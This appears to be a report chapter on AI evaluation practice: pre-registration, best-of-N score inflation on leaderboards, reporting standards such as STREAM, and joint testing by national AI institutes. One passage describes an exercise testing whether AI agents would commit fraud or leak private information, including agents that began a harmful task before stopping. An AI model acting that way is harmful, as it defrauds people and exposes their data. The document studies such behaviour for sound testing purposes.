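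The plan for twice-yearly trials depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers gives too much help to people who might misuse it, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. METR accepts that the plan doesn't work when a release can't be reversed, when the possible harm is too great or when the next trial is too far off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a trial of such a model would have to finish before the release.

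## Registering, reporting and repeating tests

A developer can run ten sound tests and still mislead people by publishing only the best result. Drug companies can also report selectively. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

Medical trials now have several safeguards against misleading results. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register in advance. The CONSORT checklist sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how many people dropped out of each group. Large trials usually run at several hospitals under one protocol, so the result doesn't depend on a single team. A regulator can examine the data, inspect the hospitals and keep a drug off the market. AI testing has some version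 of all four, but nearly all are voluntary and most are recent.

### Registering a test in advance

Hardly anyone registers AI tests publicly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks and found no links to a pre-registration. That count may overstate the problem, because the results came from leaderboards and databases that often have no place for such a link.

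The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together official testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls pre-registration best practice. The guide defines this as planning, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model. The definition doesn't mention a public register, so a team could follow it and later drop an unwelcome result without any outsider knowing.

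A developer can run a benchmark overnight on its own computers and hide the result more easily than a drug company could hide a trial with 700 patients at 20 hospitals. Registration would therefore do more good in AI than in medicine, but it would also be harder to enforce.

Registration is also awkward because testers usually have to adjust prompts and settings before a model performs well, and a prompt that happens to suit the test items will inflate the score. The NAAIMES guide recommends dividing the items. Testers explore with two to five items, tune their prompts on another 70–80%, and keep the last 20–30% for the reported score. They could then tune freely and register only the final run.

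Setting items aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If the test has 500 items and the final run uses 100 to 150 of them, the 95% interval around a score of 70% widens from 4 points either way to between 7 and 9. The guide offers its percentages for the split only as a starting point, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each on a different set of 500 items. The standard error of each score is about 2.05 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the developer can expect to publish

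70 + 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 73.2%.

Adding the usual 95% interval does little to correct for reporting only the best of ten scores. The whole interval lies above the true rate 2.5% of the time for a single test, but 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22% of the time for the best of ten independent tests. If all ten versions take the same items, their scores are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average boost from picking the best score falls from 3.2 points to 2.2.

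In practice, versions differ in ability, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 4.4 points above average, and about half of that lead will be real. Testing the chosen version again on new items would remove the half due to chance.

The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several variants there privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors too high on average, or 4.1 points in the example above. The real boost depends on how many votes each variant received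 and how much the variants differed, so it can't be calculated from the number of variants alone.

The website's operators rejected the study's conclusions. They disputed parts of the analysis, said that any company was free to submit more models, and pointed out that they had published their policy on unreleased models in 2024. Their reply addresses the charge of secret favouritism better than the statistical criticism. Even if every company may choose its best score, that score is still too high, and a large company has the resources to make more attempts. The operators could remove this bias by ignoring the private votes and rating the released model only on new ones.

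*The Leaderboard Illusion* also objects that some companies received much more data from the site than others. It estimates that even limited extra data can raise performance on a test of similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. New votes wouldn't fix this, because a model trained on such data really is better at the kind of question people ask on the site, though it may not be better at anything else.

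### What published reports leave out

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the nearest AI counterpart to CONSORT. Version 1 appeared in August 2025 and covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. A report that follows it gives an example question, the number of items, the exact model version, how the testers got the model to perform, the uncertainty in the results, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. It also states what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered that in advance. Where details could help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body, which then states publicly that it has confirmed them.

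STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for describing a poor test clearly.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and saying what would count against the conclusion. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. Gemini's best-documented test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and Opus 4's met 11 of 23. All three researchers helped to write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so these figures describe common practice and not a failure to comply.

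Reports of test results should state which version of the test was used, because the version can change how two models compare. On a virology test, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. When the test's makers later used their harder version, which requires finding every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between the two models.

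Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps on a much larger scale. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum answer length or the temperature. Some of these gaps are harmless, because certain reasoning models don't let customers set the temperature. But where both the developer and an outside tester had reported a result, outside testers gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

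### Official standards in late 2026

In the United States, the main official guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2 as a draft for voluntary use. The NAAIMES guide builds on AI 800-2 and still cited it as a draft in July 2026. A second draft, AI 200-2, by contrast, helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

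International standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India among the committee's members.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Details of chemical and biological benchmarks | Nobody |
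| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March 2026 | Clear aims, suitable benchmarks and a sound protocol | Nobody |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, comments closed in October 2026 | A four-stage method for building one's own tests | Nobody |
| NAAIMES guide | Complete, July 2026 | Pre-registration, separate items for tuning, full logs | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Company-wide processes for managing AI, without a particular model test | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
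| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published in 2022 | Methods for measuring how well a system sorts items into classes | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use since 2025 | Internal validity, external validity and reproducible evaluations | Companies that sign it |

Only the European Code is directly backed by a law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code or by other means. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies a benchmark, so two companies could both comply and still have scores that aren't comparable.

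European standards bodies have also been drafting more detailed standards under the Act, mostly for high-risk uses such as hiring. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU has formally listed a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The NAAIMES guide leaves out tests of agents, tests of propensity, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it is useful for question-and-answer tests of reasoning but hardly covers strategic behaviour. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will address agents next.

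### Three institutes test one model

The network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, is the clearest evidence of how far careful teams can disagree. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

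| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in London and Washington. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. Correcting for these differences changed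 the marks on about 83 of Singapore's answers, assuming it ran all 1,319 questions in the standard test set.

On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the results would differ, and the American team spent extra time optimising its own. Debugging can't resolve the gap, because 73.3 and 82.7 are both correct results for different conditions. Either a common protocol has to specify one set of conditions, or testers have to report the range.

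In medical terms, this was less like running a trial at several hospitals than like sending one blood sample to three laboratories.

A larger exercise followed in 2025, testing AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams from the UK, the EU and Australia agreed on baseline settings for two sets of cybersecurity tasks. The baseline was ten attempts per task, at a temperature of 0.7 and with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then tested different variations, changing one setting at a time, so the exercise measures the effect of settings more than disagreement between laboratories. Most changes made little difference. Higher temperatures worsened the results of one model, Model E, and had no clear effect on the other, Model F.

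The short official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reverses this and names Model F as the one that got worse. The full report gives the detailed results, so the summary is probably wrong, and someone who read only the summary would tune the wrong model.

Another part of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran the main tests, and people in the other countries judged the results in their own languages. Two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The cause was often an unclear rule. When agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked this as a failure, but an AI judge sometimes passed it. People also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor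 without removing the name.

Such checks are rare outside these exercises. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs they examined had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences must be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for. On a test with 135 items, two equally good runs with a correlation of 0.5 would differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time.

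### Who holds the questions, who pays and who gets access

Private test items have to stay with someone the developers can't influence. ARC Prize, a non-profit, keeps its own hidden games. In July 2026 NIST began a programme that keeps test data away from developers, starting with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A public body has less reason to favour one company, but to test the strongest private models it still has to send items to their developers' computers, as ARC Prize does.

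FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, illustrates the problems that can arise when an AI developer funds a benchmark. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after OpenAI had announced a high score for o3. Epoch AI withheld some questions from OpenAI as a check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the others, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not.

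A test can be reliable even when a company funds it. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and their fees fund part of the FDA's work, but the FDA can demand the data and refuse approval regardless of who paid. AI testers have no such power in most countries. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements. It lists work with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A company that disliked the findings could decline to take part next time, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. Testers don't need a company's cooperation to test open-weight models, and the British and American institutes tested one of these, Kimi K3, together.

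Ordinary customers may not have a right to test the AI products they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a contract for an AI product with a clause forbidding any "test or review". The company dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies are better protected, because government rules require them to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and to avoid contracts that would prevent such testing.

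Access also limits what testers can publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends openness about methods but advises withholding details that could help an attacker or spoil the test. This advice is reasonable, but it means readers will always have to trust someone on the most dangerous subjects.

### Whether to make standards binding now

The first argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have achieved little. Developers document their own tests worse than outsiders do, and they write their reports under pressure to release the product. A company that publishes an unflattering result is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A binding rule removes that disadvantage. Delay can also do harm, especially with open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. Many specialists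 want to move faster. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) identifies the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards as a common theme of a meeting of nearly 200 people, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus that the gap needs closing promptly.

Opponents of early rules worry that they would lock in weak tests. In the 2025 cybersecurity exercise, for example, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, so 2.5 million would have looked like a sensible legal standard. By 2026, UK AISI was reporting that larger limits revealed higher success rates and changed how fast capabilities seemed to advance. Laboratories that kept to the 2.5 million limit would have got matching results but underestimated the newer models.

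Experts still disagree about basic points. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that in early 2026 the network had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. Writing a standard also doesn't make people use it. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," a NIST report's author told GovCIO Media & Research.

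The objection is strong against a law that fixes particular items, settings or pass marks, but much weaker against a duty to register important tests, report every run and let outside testers check the results. Those duties would have made sense for the tests of 2024 and would still make sense for today's. Similarly, registering a medical trial doesn't dictate which outcome the researchers measure.

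Such a law would still let a company choose an easy test and report it perfectly. A regulator would need the power to require a harder test and enough skilled staff to choose it.
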